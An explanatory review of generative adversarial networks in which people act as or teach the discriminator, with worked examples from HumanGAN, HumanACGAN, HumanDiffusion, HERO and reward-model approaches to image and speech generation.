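# Human and machine judges in one discriminator: adversarial training with people in the loop

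## How a discriminator trains a generator, and where people can enter

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn by competing. One, the generator, produces samples such as images, speech, text, or the actions of a robot. The other, the discriminator, scores each sample as real or fake, and the generator learns from these scores. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this arrangement and compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police, where each side's progress forces the other to improve until nobody can tell counterfeit notes from genuine ones.

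In nearly all GANs the discriminator is a machine. The people who will look at the images or listen to the speech have their own views about what is acceptable, and some researchers have brought those views into the discriminator by having people either replace the machine or teach it. An obvious next step is a mixed evaluator, which combines human and machine judgments. It is still mostly unknown whether a mixed evaluator would catch failures that a machine alone misses, because most of the relevant experiments tested mixed judging without training a generator on the result.

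### The game

The generator, written G, is a function that turns random numbers z into a sample G(z). What it produces depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The discriminator, D, has weights too. It takes a sample x and returns a single number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data rather than from the generator. Both networks play over one quantity, V, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

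min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real samples in the first term and over generated ones in the second. With natural logarithms, V is about −0.21 for a discriminator that gives every real sample 0.9 and every fake 0.1, and about −1.39 for one that gives every sample 0.5. So the discriminator raises V by being confidently right, while the generator lowers it by pushing the discriminator's answers back towards 0.5.

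Each round of training adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise V on a batch of real and generated samples, then adjusts the generator's weights slightly to lower V on a fresh batch of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one, the option needing the least computation. Training the discriminator to its optimum each round would take too much computation, and on a finite dataset the discriminator would overfit the training examples.

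A score alone carries no information about what to change. The method works because both networks are differentiable: a computer can calculate how much the score would move if each pixel changed slightly, and how much each pixel would move if each of the generator's weights did. Multiplying these slopes (and adding up over the pixels) gives the effect of every weight on the score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, write the product out for the common version of the game, in which the generator's loss is −log D(G(z)):

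gradient for the generator = −(1 / D(x)) × (slope of D at x) × (slope of G in its weights)

In a toy example, a generator outputs the brightness of one pixel. The current sample scores 0.5, the score rises by 2 per unit of brightness, and brightness rises by 3 per unit of some weight. The gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is −(1/0.5) × 2 × 3 = −12. Training moves against the gradient, so the weight increases and the pixel gets brighter. If the score did not change with brightness, the gradient would be zero and the weight would not change, however wrong the pixel looked.

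The generator has no direct access to the training data. Goodfellow (2017) notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that it learns about the data only through the discriminator, and calls this "a strange kind of reinforcement learning", meaning learning from rewards. It is strange because the generator receives the reward's gradient as well as the reward, and because the reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns. A person who listens to a clip and answers "fake" supplies a score but no gradient, which is the main technical obstacle to using people as the discriminator.

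### The optimal discriminator

For a generator that holds still, the best possible discriminator has an exact form. Write p_data(x) for the density of the training data at x, roughly how often samples like x occur there, and p_gen(x) for the generator's density at the same point. Then:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

If the data density at some image is 0.3 and the generator's is 0.1, the discriminator's optimal score there is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. This is because its payoff at that image is 0.3 log y + 0.1 log(1 − y), where y is the score it gives, and any expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a / (a + b).

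That 0.75 compares frequencies, though it can easily be mistaken for a measure of quality. If the generator produces the same image more often, until its density there is also 0.3, the optimal score drops to 0.5 even though the image is unchanged. At a density of 0.9, the score drops to 0.25. The score is high where the generator produces too little and low where it produces too much, so moving samples toward higher scores evens out the difference.

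Goodfellow and colleagues showed that when the discriminator is optimal, the generator's loss equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the training distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence measures how much the two differ and is zero only when they are identical. The ideal game therefore ends when the generator reproduces the training distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input. The convergence proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Its guarantee doesn't cover actual training, which adjusts the weights of finite networks.

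### Vanishing gradients and mode collapse

Making a discriminator more accurate often doesn't make it better at training the generator. Early in training, the fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − D) is almost flat when D is near 0. A discriminator usually computes a raw number and squashes it to between 0 and 1. For a sample that scores 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that raw number has size 0.01, whereas the slope of log D is 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(z))), which keeps the same fixed point and gives a much stronger gradient at the start.

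Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that the problem is more fundamental, because real and generated images each occupy thin slices of the space of all possible images, and two such slices hardly ever overlap. When they don't overlap, there is a perfect discriminator whose slope is zero almost everywhere on both slices. They checked this by training a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing the generator, and then training a new discriminator from scratch. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps. With the log D version, the gradients grew but became noisy, and updates made with them lowered sample quality.

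In his tutorial, Goodfellow is less concerned about the discriminator overpowering the generator, because the discriminator estimates the density ratio correctly only when it is optimal. He recommends fixing vanishing gradients by choosing a better loss. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) describes a dilemma between inaccurate feedback from a bad discriminator and almost no feedback from a very good one. On either view, human input that makes the discriminator more accurate does not necessarily make it more useful for training the generator.

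The other problem is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different random inputs to the same output. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, as when a generator produces many pictures of the same dog. He attributes collapse to the order in which the two networks are optimized. If the discriminator is held fixed, the generator does best by always producing the one sample that the discriminator scores highest. The discriminator then learns to reject that sample and the generator moves on to another, so training can cycle without the generator ever reproducing the full variety of the data.

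The discriminator's size also matters. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator with p parameters cannot reliably separate a full distribution from one made of only about p/ε² distinct samples (ignoring logarithmic factors), where ε is the gap one is willing to ignore. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) reports what it calls a crude first test of whether this happens in practice. Across eight discriminator sizes, the diversity of the generator's output grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. With the two smallest discriminators, a batch of 400 images contained duplicates at least half the time.

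A judge, human or machine, can catch mode collapse only by comparing samples with one another. Adding people therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem, because someone who rates one clip at a time has no way to notice that the last fifty were the same.

### What a machine discriminator can miss

A machine discriminator measures how far the generator's output is from the training data, but only through differences that its architecture and training let it detect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, explains that a small measured distance can mean either that the generator matches the data or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the mismatch.

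A discriminator may never have learned the relevant feature. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 real images, altered the strength of their high frequencies (the finest detail), and fed them to the discriminator of StyleGAN, a well-known image generator. Its average score barely changed unless they altered a wide band of frequencies. They attribute this to the layers that shrink the image, which blur or scramble fine detail. When they added a small second classifier that uses only the frequency spectrum, and trained the generator against both, the spectra of the generated faces came much closer to those of real ones.

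Researchers disagree about this diagnosis. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) finds that discriminators rely on high-frequency detail as a shortcut, and recommends removing that detail from training, which is roughly the opposite fix. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) notes that most earlier work blames the way generators enlarge images, not the discriminator. Both the insensitivity and the shortcut might be real, in different networks or frequency bands. Whatever the cause, if changing a feature doesn't change the discriminator's score, the gradient gives the generator no push to fix that feature.

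Human judges often miss fine spectral errors that a simple frequency analysis detects. Goodfellow's tutorial shows errors from 2016 GANs that people would easily spot, including animals with the wrong number of body parts and a "Fallout Cow" that stands on two legs and on four at once. Image generators have improved enormously since then, so these examples illustrate a type of error but are little evidence of how often it occurs now.

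A discriminator can also model its training data closely and still miss a failure, because the data may not define what people want. If a speech dataset contains a lot of hiss, a generator that reproduces the hiss faithfully will score 0.5 with an optimal discriminator, which indicates a perfect match, but listeners will still dislike the result. The data can also be too narrow. *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people accept processed voices that no human speaker ever produced. The range of samples that people accept as natural, called the human-acceptable distribution, can therefore be wider than the training data, and an ordinary GAN penalises the generator for producing samples in that extra range.

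*A failure missed by a machine-only judge* is a sample, or a set of samples taken together, that is defective by a standard independent of the judges being compared, but that the machine discriminator scores as real or acceptable. The standard may be the sample's known origin, a fact somebody has checked, or the considered verdict of a separate panel. Without it, every disagreement between person and machine would count as a catch for the person, even when the person is wrong. The hiss fits this definition, but an unusual but acceptable voice that the machine rejects does not, because the machine's error there is being too strict. If a mixed evaluator rejects a defective sample, that shows only that it can detect the failure. To show that it also helps in training, somebody has to train a generator on its verdicts and find that the generator produces fewer such samples.

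### Where people can enter

People can take part at four places in this game, and the places differ in how close a person stands to the score.

The demonstrator has the most distant role. People perform a task, and recordings of their behaviour serve as the training data, so the discriminator learns to tell human behaviour from the generator's. Researchers had already applied GANs to this kind of imitation learning by the time of Goodfellow's tutorial. The demonstrators set the target, but nobody asks them about the generator's samples, so they have no chance to object if it fails in a way the discriminator cannot detect.

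People can also label data for a machine discriminator. They mark samples as good or bad, or choose the better of two, and a network trained on their answers then does the scoring. This network is a learned human model, usually called a reward model in work on language models. It still provides a gradient for the generator, and it requires no human time at each training step. But the generator is trained against an approximation of human judgement, including any gaps in that approximation.

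A person and a machine can share the verdict, with some rule for combining their answers. Fujii and colleagues listed such a "human-computer discriminator" as future work but did not build one. The most similar system above, from Chen and colleagues, has two machine judges and adds the ordinary discriminator score and the spectral classifier's score with equal weights. They found that the spectral classifier gave poor gradients, so they stopped using those gradients and used its score only to adjust how strongly each sample counts. A human rating could in principle weight samples in the same way, since weighting doesn't require a gradient from the rater. But the direction of every change would still come from the machine discriminator, and it isn't clear how far reweighting alone could correct a feature that the discriminator can't detect.

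Finally, people can serve as the whole discriminator by judging samples directly. Fujii and colleagues trained a small generator of vowel sounds this way, with no real speech in its training objective. *HumanACGAN* (2021) extended the method by asking listeners to judge both how natural a sound is and how acceptable it is as an example of its intended class. In both systems, listeners compare two slightly altered versions of the same sound, and their preferences replace the slope that a machine discriminator would provide.

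## Training a generator directly on human judgements

In HumanGAN, the system that Fujii and colleagues built, the generator is an ordinary neural network, so a computer can still calculate how each weight affects each feature of the sound. The only part it cannot calculate is the slope of the score with respect to the sound, which it estimates from the listeners' comparisons.

### Estimating a slope from comparisons

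The objective is simpler than an ordinary GAN's:

V = D(G(z₁)) + D(G(z₂)) + ... + D(G(z_N))

D(x) is now the degree to which listeners accept sound x as natural, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the generator to raise the sum of D(x) over N generated sounds. D has no weights to adjust because its values come directly from the listeners' answers.

To estimate the slope of D at a generated sound x, HumanGAN borrows natural evolution strategies, a method for optimising a function whose formula is unknown:

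1. The computer draws a random change Δ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each feature.
2. It synthesises two sounds, x + Δ and x − Δ.
3. A crowdworker listens to both and answers on a five-point scale, where 1 means that the first is clearly more natural, 3 that they are equal, and 5 that the second is clearly more natural.
4. The computer converts the answers 1 to 5 into 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The result stands in for D(x + Δ) − D(x − Δ).
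5. After R such comparisons, the computer multiplies each answer by its Δ, adds up the products and divides by 2σR.

slope of D at x ≈ (1 / (2σR)) × sum of (answer × Δ)

Suppose a sound sits at (2.0, 1.0) in a space with two features, with σ = 1 and R = 2. The first random change is (0.5, −1.0), so the listener compares (2.5, 0.0) with (1.5, 2.0) and finds the first somewhat more natural, an answer of +0.5. The second change is (−0.8, 0.3). Here the listener compares (1.2, 1.3) with (2.8, 0.7) and somewhat prefers the second, an answer of −0.5. The estimate is:

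(1/4) × [0.5 × (0.5, −1.0) − 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.3)] = (1/4) × (0.65, −0.65) ≈ (0.16, −0.16)

In both pairs the listener preferred the sound with more of the first feature and less of the second, so the estimated gradient is positive for the first feature and negative for the second. Backpropagation uses this estimate to compute a gradient for each of the generator's weights. If increasing a weight by one unit raises the first feature by 3 and the second by 1, this sound contributes 3 × 0.1625 − 1 × 0.1625 = 0.325 to that weight's gradient. At HumanGAN's learning rate of 0.0015, the weight goes up by about 0.0005, plus whatever the other sounds contribute.

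The method works because D is roughly linear close to x, so the difference in D between the two versions is about twice the slope times Δ. Multiplying by Δ again and averaging over many random changes leaves 2σ² times the slope. Strictly, the divisor should therefore contain σ², as it does in *HumanACGAN* and in the general form given in *Communication Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Based on Evolution Strategies* (2023). HumanGAN's version returns σ times the slope. The two agree at σ = 1, the value Fujii and colleagues used, and otherwise differ only by a rescaling of the learning rate.

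A scale with five possible answers is coarse. A listener comparing a sound at 0.6 with one at 0.5 should report 0.1, but the nearest answers on the scale are 0 and 0.5. This probably matters less than one might expect. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) proved that for smooth functions, even an answer of only "better" or "worse" gives a usable direction on average, as long as the perturbations are small and the slope isn't already close to zero. Their proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, but their method also worked with noisy rankings in simulation.

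### One vowel in two dimensions

Fujii and colleagues tested HumanGAN on the Japanese vowel /a/, using recordings of 199 female speakers. They described each vowel by its spectral envelope, a curve of 513 numbers that gives the strength of the sound at each frequency. They reduced these to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most, and scaled both so that the real speakers had mean 0 and variance 1 on each. Every synthetic vowel took its other properties, including pitch, from one speaker near the average. The synthesiser repeated a single 5-millisecond frame 200 times to make a one-second vowel.

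Before training anything, the researchers divided the two-dimensional space into a grid, synthesised a sound for each cell, and had 96 crowdworkers rate the sounds for naturalness, with at least five listeners per cell. Listeners accepted sounds well outside the range of the real speakers as natural.

The generator was small, with two hidden layers of four units each and 42 weights, counting biases. In each of four rounds, it produced 100 sounds, listeners compared five perturbed pairs for each sound, and the computer updated the weights. This required 2,000 comparisons in total. Over the rounds, the sounds moved towards the parts of the map that listeners had rated highly. Average acceptability also rose for sounds made from new random inputs, so the improvement wasn't limited to the inputs used in training.

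So human comparisons can train a generator without a machine discriminator, at least at this size. Fujii and colleagues also claim that HumanGAN models the human-acceptable distribution accurately and that an ordinary GAN cannot, but their evidence for this is much weaker. They didn't train an ordinary GAN for comparison. They assumed that it would learn the spread of the real speakers, which theory predicts for an ideal GAN but which may not hold for a finite one. They also report no numerical measure of how well the generator's output covers the accepted region. A rise in average acceptability doesn't show good coverage, because a generator that produced only one excellent vowel would score even higher.

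It's also unclear how far the gap between real data and human acceptance extends beyond vowels. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) compared people's judgements of image pairs with the difference in a generative model's loss between the two images. The correlation peaked at .84 for faces and .64 for physical scenes (about 71% and 41% of the variance). The models also reproduced the Thatcher effect, in which people fail to notice upside-down eyes and mouths when the whole face is upside down. A model trained only on data can therefore match a good deal of human judgement about images. But these correlations don't contradict the vowel maps, because a model can rank pairs much as people do and still put the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable in a different place.

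### Collapse, silence and step size

Fujii and colleagues list several ways in which training fails, and the most serious follows directly from the objective. If a generator makes two sounds equally often, and people accept one at 0.9 and the other at 0.8, its average acceptance is 0.85. If it drops the second sound, the average rises to 0.9. An ordinary discriminator would penalize the overproduced sound, but listeners who judge one pair at a time keep preferring it. Nothing in HumanGAN's training counteracts this, so training that runs long enough should end in mode collapse. *HumanDiffusion* (Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues, 2023) confirms that HumanGAN's training has to stop early to avoid this. The vowel experiment ran for four rounds, which kept costs down and may also be part of the reason its output stayed varied.

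Vanishing gradients also occur with human judges, but for a different reason than with a machine discriminator. If both versions of a sound are so bad that neither resembles a voice, a sensible listener answers 3, the computer records 0, and the generator learns nothing. Fujii and colleagues dealt with this by re-randomising the generator until its first outputs covered the better-rated parts of the acceptability map. They stress that the map played no part in training. It was not used in the updates, but choosing the starting point did require knowing roughly where the acceptable sounds were. 96 listeners can draw such a map for two features, but nobody could draw one for hundreds.

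The size of the perturbation has to suit human hearing. If σ is too small, the two versions sound identical and every answer is 3. If it is too large, the versions are too far apart for the comparison to reflect the slope at x. Fujii and colleagues tried several values and chose σ = 1, a full standard deviation of the variation between real speakers, so their "slope" is an average over quite a wide region. Tang and colleagues derive a similar rule from theory, that the perturbation should be the smallest that people can still distinguish.

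This floor limits which failures a human discriminator can correct. A machine discriminator provides a slope for arbitrarily small changes, but people provide none for defects they can't hear or see at any useful perturbation size, such as the fine spectral errors that a simple frequency analysis detects.

### The cost of asking

The number of comparisons is the product of training rounds, generated samples and perturbations per sample. All three were small in the vowel experiment. The number of features, which affects how many perturbations each sample needs, was also small.

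For a rough calculation, suppose that listeners make no errors, that D is linear near x, and that the estimate has the σ² scaling. The estimate's squared error then averages (d + 1)/R times the squared length of the true slope, where d is the number of features. With d = 2 and R = 5, that ratio is 0.6, which is noisy but tolerable because the noise partly cancels across the 100 sounds. Keeping the ratio at 0.6 with the original 513 features would require an R of about 857, or some 343,000 comparisons for the same 100 sounds and four rounds. At ten seconds per comparison, listening time would grow from under six hours to about 950.

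Four rounds is very few for training a neural network. Ueda and colleagues later ran a HumanGAN for 10,000 iterations, using a computer model of the listeners instead of people. At HumanGAN's 500 comparisons per iteration, people would have needed to give five million answers, which would have taken nearly 14,000 hours.

Tang and colleagues' theory supports this. Their guaranteed bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of features and T the number of rounds, so keeping the bound constant as d grows takes proportionally more rounds. On their test functions, with a simulated judge, ranking 10 candidates in full worked better than choosing the best of 100, even though the ranking implies only 45 pairwise comparisons and the choice implies 99. The 99 comparisons all involve the same winner, so much of their information overlaps. Tang and colleagues leave it to future experiments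 to determine whether ranking saves enough queries to justify the effort.

### Asking about the class as well

HumanGAN can learn to make an acceptable vowel but has no means of making a particular one on request. *HumanACGAN* gives its generator a label, /i/ or /e/, along with the random input, and asks listeners two questions about each perturbed pair: which version is more natural, and which sounds more like the labelled vowel. Listeners never have to name the vowel. Each question yields its own estimated slope, and the generator follows a weighted sum:

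combined slope = naturalness slope + λ × class slope

The experiment used λ = 2. If the naturalness slope at some sound is (0.2, 0) and the class slope is (−0.3, 0.1), the combined slope is (−0.4, 0.2). Following it makes the sound a better example of its vowel but slightly less natural. Whoever sets λ decides which judgement takes priority when the two conflict. A machine discriminator's slope could be added to the same sum, which would be one way to build the joint human-computer discriminator that Fujii and colleagues proposed.

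The set-up otherwise followed HumanGAN's, with 199 speakers and two principal components. In each of four rounds, the generator made 50 sounds and listeners judged five pairs for each, giving 1,000 pairs and 2,000 answers in total. The perturbations were larger than HumanGAN's, at σ = 2. Before training, 105 listeners mapped naturalness and class acceptability, and for both vowels the accepted region was again wider than the region the real data covered. After training, 160 listeners rated the output, and the average rating rose on both questions, for new random inputs as well as those used in training.

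The initial sounds were again hand-picked. They had to cover the well-rated regions, and the two vowels' sounds had to overlap so that there was some confusion to remove. The paper reports no run without the class question, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from that question. It also lists mode collapse, vanishing gradients and the limits on data size and dimension as remaining problems.

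### HumanDiffusion

Ueda and colleagues addressed the collapse by changing the goal. Their system, HumanDiffusion, treats acceptability as a probability distribution, dividing D(x) by its total over all sounds, and is designed to sample from that distribution rather than find the sounds with the highest acceptability. A sound with an acceptability of 0.8 should then appear twice as often as one at 0.4, whereas a fully trained HumanGAN would produce only the first.

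To draw the samples, HumanDiffusion uses Langevin dynamics, a procedure that moves a sound many times in small steps:

next x = x + (ε²/2) × (slope of log D at x) + ε × (random noise)

The slope pulls each sound towards better-accepted regions, while the noise scatters the sounds so they don't all end up at the peak. If the steps are small enough and there are enough of them, the density of the sounds becomes proportional to D.

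The slope of log D equals the slope of D divided by D itself, so the system needs an estimate of how natural a sound is as well as which way to improve it. Listeners therefore rated both sounds in each pair separately, on sliders from 0 to 1, although Ueda and colleagues observe that people are better at comparing than at rating. The researchers took 100 real /a/ vowels, drew three points scattered widely around each, and collected ratings of 20 perturbed pairs per point. In total, 150 listeners gave 12,000 ratings of 6,000 pairs. The researchers then trained a network to predict both D and its slope, and HumanDiffusion used this network for sampling with no further human input.

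The real vowels had a variance of 1.0 on each feature, and HumanDiffusion's had 9.2 and 8.9. In a separate test, 40 listeners gave the generated sounds an average of 69 out of 100, against 73 for real ones. Each listener rated 20 sounds from a pool of 400, so each sound got only about two ratings, and the averages are more informative than any single score. Ueda and colleagues also trained a HumanGAN on the slopes from the same network, and it collapsed unless they stopped training early. Since both systems followed the same learned slopes, the comparison indicates that HumanGAN's objective caused the collapse. It is weaker evidence of how HumanGAN would behave if listeners gave new answers in every round.

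HumanDiffusion uses real data to deal with vanishing gradients. Beyond about five standard deviations from the average speaker, the gradients from listeners' judgements were close to zero, so the researchers added an artificial pull towards the real recordings there. Without it, the sampling didn't converge. How far the generated sounds spread from the average speaker must therefore depend partly on the strength of that pull. The researchers chose that strength, so the abstract's claim that the method works "without any heuristics" is overstated.

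The reported settings also can't be quite right. With a step size of 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, the noise would move a sound by only about 0.03 in total (0.0001 × √100,000), far too little to raise the variance from 1 to 9. The step size was probably larger than the paper states or defined differently, and anyone trying to reproduce the width would need to know which.

### Starting from a generator that already works

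All these vowel systems work with two features, and each paper leaves larger problems to future work. Researchers who used live human judgement with larger generators have mostly avoided the problem of high dimensionality by starting from a model that already produces decent samples, and often by keeping its weights fixed.

Tang and colleagues used human rankings to improve pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They perturbed the random noise from which the model makes an image, ranked the resulting images, and moved the noise in a direction estimated from the rankings. Fingers and eyes became more accurate in the examples they show. When they replaced the rankings with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, the images sometimes came out worse than the originals. People may have caught flaws that the CLIP scores did not reflect, but the researchers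 did the ranking themselves and the evidence is a handful of pictures. The method also changed only the generator's input, so the generator itself was not trained.

*VoiceX* (2024) applies a similar idea to synthetic speech. It describes a voice by ten numbers, changes them at random, and has the user choose between the old voice and the new one. This needs no slope, but each choice tests only one random change. Kumada, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) identify a related difficulty in *Diffusion Crossover* for evolutionary methods that rely on human preference. Such methods ought to combine the good features of two candidates, but it's hard to define a meaningful combination in the high-dimensional representations of modern generators, so the search falls back on random changes.

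In these systems people choose among things the generator can already make. *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning* (2026) formally models the person as a filter that accepts some of the generator's output. The model only applies if the generator gives some probability to everything in the target distribution, because a filter can't add what is missing. HumanGAN's slopes, by contrast, can in principle move a generator into regions where it produced nothing before, provided that listeners can still hear a difference along the way.

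Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HERO*, went further and changed Stable Diffusion's weights while a person judged its output. Their method is reinforcement learning, which needs no slope from the person. The generator assigns a probability to each image it makes, and a computer can calculate how every weight affects that probability. The update multiplies this by the image's reward, so well-rewarded images become more likely:

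change in weights ∝ reward × slope of the log probability of the image

The generator's own randomness provides the variation that HumanGAN gets from perturbations. In each round, the person marks images as good or bad and picks the best one. A small network then learns to place the good images close to the best one and the bad images further away. An image's reward is its closeness to the best one. The next round starts from noise similar to the noise that produced the good images.

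On the prompt "1 hand", HERO raised the share of normal-looking hands from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 human verdicts. An earlier method, D3PO, reached 33.3% with about 5,000, but that figure comes from its own paper and so from different judges. HERO used fewer verdicts on a very large image model than HumanGAN used to train a model with 42 weights, because Stable Diffusion had already learned from an enormous collection of images and the person only had to shift its behaviour, mostly on one prompt at a time. On four other prompts HERO succeeded at least 75% of the time, but the people who gave the feedback also judged success, so those results measure how well the model fitted the people who trained it.

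Generating more of the next round's images from the noise that produced the single best image sped up training, but here too it could reduce variety, or leave the model stuck on a mediocre result. Hiranaka and colleagues settled on generating half from that noise and half from the noise behind the other good images.

They also tried using the verdicts directly as rewards, 1 for a good image and 0 for a bad one. For a prompt about a narcissus and its reflection, Stable Diffusion succeeded about 40% of the time before any feedback. Training on 512 verdicts raised that to 78% with the plain rewards and to 91% with the full method. They suggest that the plain rewards are the same for an image that barely passes and one that is nearly the best, while the learned measure of closeness can differ between the two.

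## Teaching a machine discriminator from human labels

HERO already placed a small network between the person and the generator, but somebody still had to judge images in every round. With a model trained to predict human judgments, people can label one batch of outputs, and the generator can then train on the model's predictions for thousands of steps. This requires much less human labeling.

### The labelling loop

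The full design has five steps:

1. Researchers choose some of the generator's outputs, either at random or by a rule. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on learning rewards from people, trained several predictors and gave priority to the cases on which they disagreed.
2. People label the outputs with a rating, a yes or no, or a choice of the better of two.
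3. A network learns to predict the labels.
4. The generator trains to raise the predicted label, usually with a second loss that keeps its outputs from changing too much.
5. People label a sample of the changed generator's outputs, and the network trains again.

Skipping the last step saves human time but can teach the agent the wrong behavior, even while the predictions keep improving. The 2017 paper tested this by collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on and on. The early labels described a beginner's play, so once the agent played differently, the predictor captured only part of what people wanted.

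### A model of user behaviour as an extra loss

Lampinen, So and colleagues (2017), in *Improving image generative models with human interactions*, applied the design to a GAN that made small landscape pictures. They wanted pictures that users would respond to well, for example by clicking on a web page that had one as its background. They trained a network, R, to predict the share of positive responses to a picture, and added its prediction to the generator's usual objective:

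generator's objective (to be maximised) = average of log D(G(z)) + 1000 × average of R(G(z))

D, the ordinary discriminator, kept learning as the generator changed, while R stayed frozen for all 50,000 training steps. Lampinen and colleagues decided against making R an extra output of D because D has to keep adapting to new images, and its predictions of user behaviour would drift without new labels to correct them.

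Lampinen and colleagues chose the weight of 1000 to make the two terms similar in size. In the formula as printed, though, an increase of 0.01 in R has the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in D. In exchange for a higher predicted response, the generator often produced fewer kinds of picture after tuning than before. They kept the D term partly because it keeps the pictures close to real ones, where R's predictions are more reliable.

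With real users, this sum would be a mixed evaluator, because the generator would have to satisfy both a machine's test of realism and a model of human responses. But no users took part, and the researchers calculated the "responses" from formulas, such as how much red a picture contains or how strongly it activates some part of VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They then added the random error they would expect from showing each of 1,000 pictures 1,000 times. They describe this as a small amount of data. The number of pictures is small, but collecting the data from people would take a million showings.

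The system raised most of these simulated scores. Pictures tuned for blue became visibly bluer. When the target was one colour on the left and another on the right, the generator partly met it by removing the third colour from the whole picture. Three-colour targets took ten times as much training, and their scores improved significantly in two cases out of three. The gains were smaller for deeper layers of VGG-16, which respond to more complex features. Lampinen and colleagues concede that pictures tuned to raise the network's "magpie" score would almost certainly not look more like magpies to a person.

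They tried a second round of labelling on two of the layers. For the earlier layer, every generator improved again, though by less than in the first round, but for the later one, many got worse. So new labels don't guarantee progress, although the researchers thought better settings might have helped.

In *Domain Adaptation based on Human Feedback for Enhancing Generative Model Denoising Abilities*, Park and Kang (2023) tried to adapt a generator that removed noise from images of the handwritten digit 0 so that it would work on pictures of clothes. People labeled 10,000 of its denoised clothing pictures as good or bad. A second network, built like a GAN discriminator, learned to predict these labels and then stayed frozen while the generator trained.

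Using the learned judge alone made the generator's output worse. Park and Kang measured how closely the output matched the clean original, in decibels, where higher is better. On 60,000 clothing pictures outside the labelled set, the average fell from 24.3 to 18.0. When they added two losses that penalised the generator for moving away from its own earlier outputs, the average instead rose from 24.3 to 25.8. The labels helped a little, but only when the generator was strongly limited in how far it could follow them.

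### Eight attributes inside the discriminator

A learned model of human judgement can also become part of the discriminator. In *Human Annotations Improve GAN Performances*, Duan, Ong and Zhao (2019) collected labels for 600 images from a GAN and 400 real ones, all 64 pixels wide. Ten crowdworkers rated each image from 1 to 5 on eight attributes: colour, illuminance, object, people, scene, texture (meaning repeated patterns), realism and weirdness. Workers rated five images a second time, and the researchers rejected the whole batch if the two sets of answers differed too much.

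The real images averaged 4.13 for realism and 2.29 for weirdness, while the generated ones averaged 3.17 and 3.60. The two groups did not differ significantly on colour or scene. The GAN had apparently learned to produce plausible colours but not plausible objects.

Duan and colleagues then trained an attribute network to predict the eight average ratings from an image, and froze it. During GAN training, each image went through both this network and the ordinary discriminator, and one last layer combined their outputs:

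final score = weighted sum of the discriminator's own features + weighted sum of the eight predicted ratings

If the last layer gave realism a weight of +1, weirdness a weight of −1 and everything else 0, the average real image would score 4.13 − 2.29 = 1.84 and the average generated one 3.17 − 3.60 = −0.43. The labels gave the discriminator eight extra measurements, and training set their actual weights to whatever best separated real images from generated ones. The loss had no term that rewarded the generator for realism or penalized it for weirdness. If the real images had been weirder than the generated ones, the same training would have pushed the generator towards weirdness.

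With an attribute network based on VGG-16, the inception score, which uses a classifier to measure how recognisable and varied images are, rose from 9.91 to 11.11. The distance between generated and real images in a network's features also improved slightly, from 0.463 to 0.450. Attribute networks based on two other designs raised the inception score by less and made the distance slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, a different set of small images, adding the attributes lowered the inception score from 7.86 to 6.77. The researchers suspect that their attribute network was inaccurate on images of a different size.

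It isn't clear that the human labels caused the improvement. The attribute networks started from classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and the inception score comes from a classifier trained on the same collection. Features learned from ImageNet might have raised the score regardless of how the crowdworkers rated the images. When Duan and colleagues replaced the eight ratings with random numbers as a control, the score dropped to 7.07. That drop is odd, since the last layer could have learned to ignore the noise. A better control would have been the same attribute network trained on shuffled ratings. The researchers also didn't have people rate the final images, and they admit that many contained meaningless blotches of colour.

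### RORem

In *RORem*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the whole loop three times, with people labelling at the start of each round. RORem removes a chosen object from a photograph and fills the gap with background. Li and colleagues started with an existing image generator and first trained it on about 60,000 examples from public datasets.

In each round, the current system removed objects from 10,000 photographs, and ten annotators decided whether each removal had worked. Leftover pieces, blur and invented objects all counted as failures. The successful removals went into the training data for another 50,000 training steps. The annotators' yes and no answers also trained a discriminator to score removals from 0 to 1. The discriminator then scored a much larger batch of new removals, and those above 0.9 went into the training data too.

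The generator never receives a gradient from this discriminator. It learns to reproduce the removals that the annotators or the discriminator accepted, so their judgments affect only which examples it learns from. This makes the setup less adversarial than a GAN and probably harder to exploit, because the generator can't follow the score toward unusual outputs between rounds.

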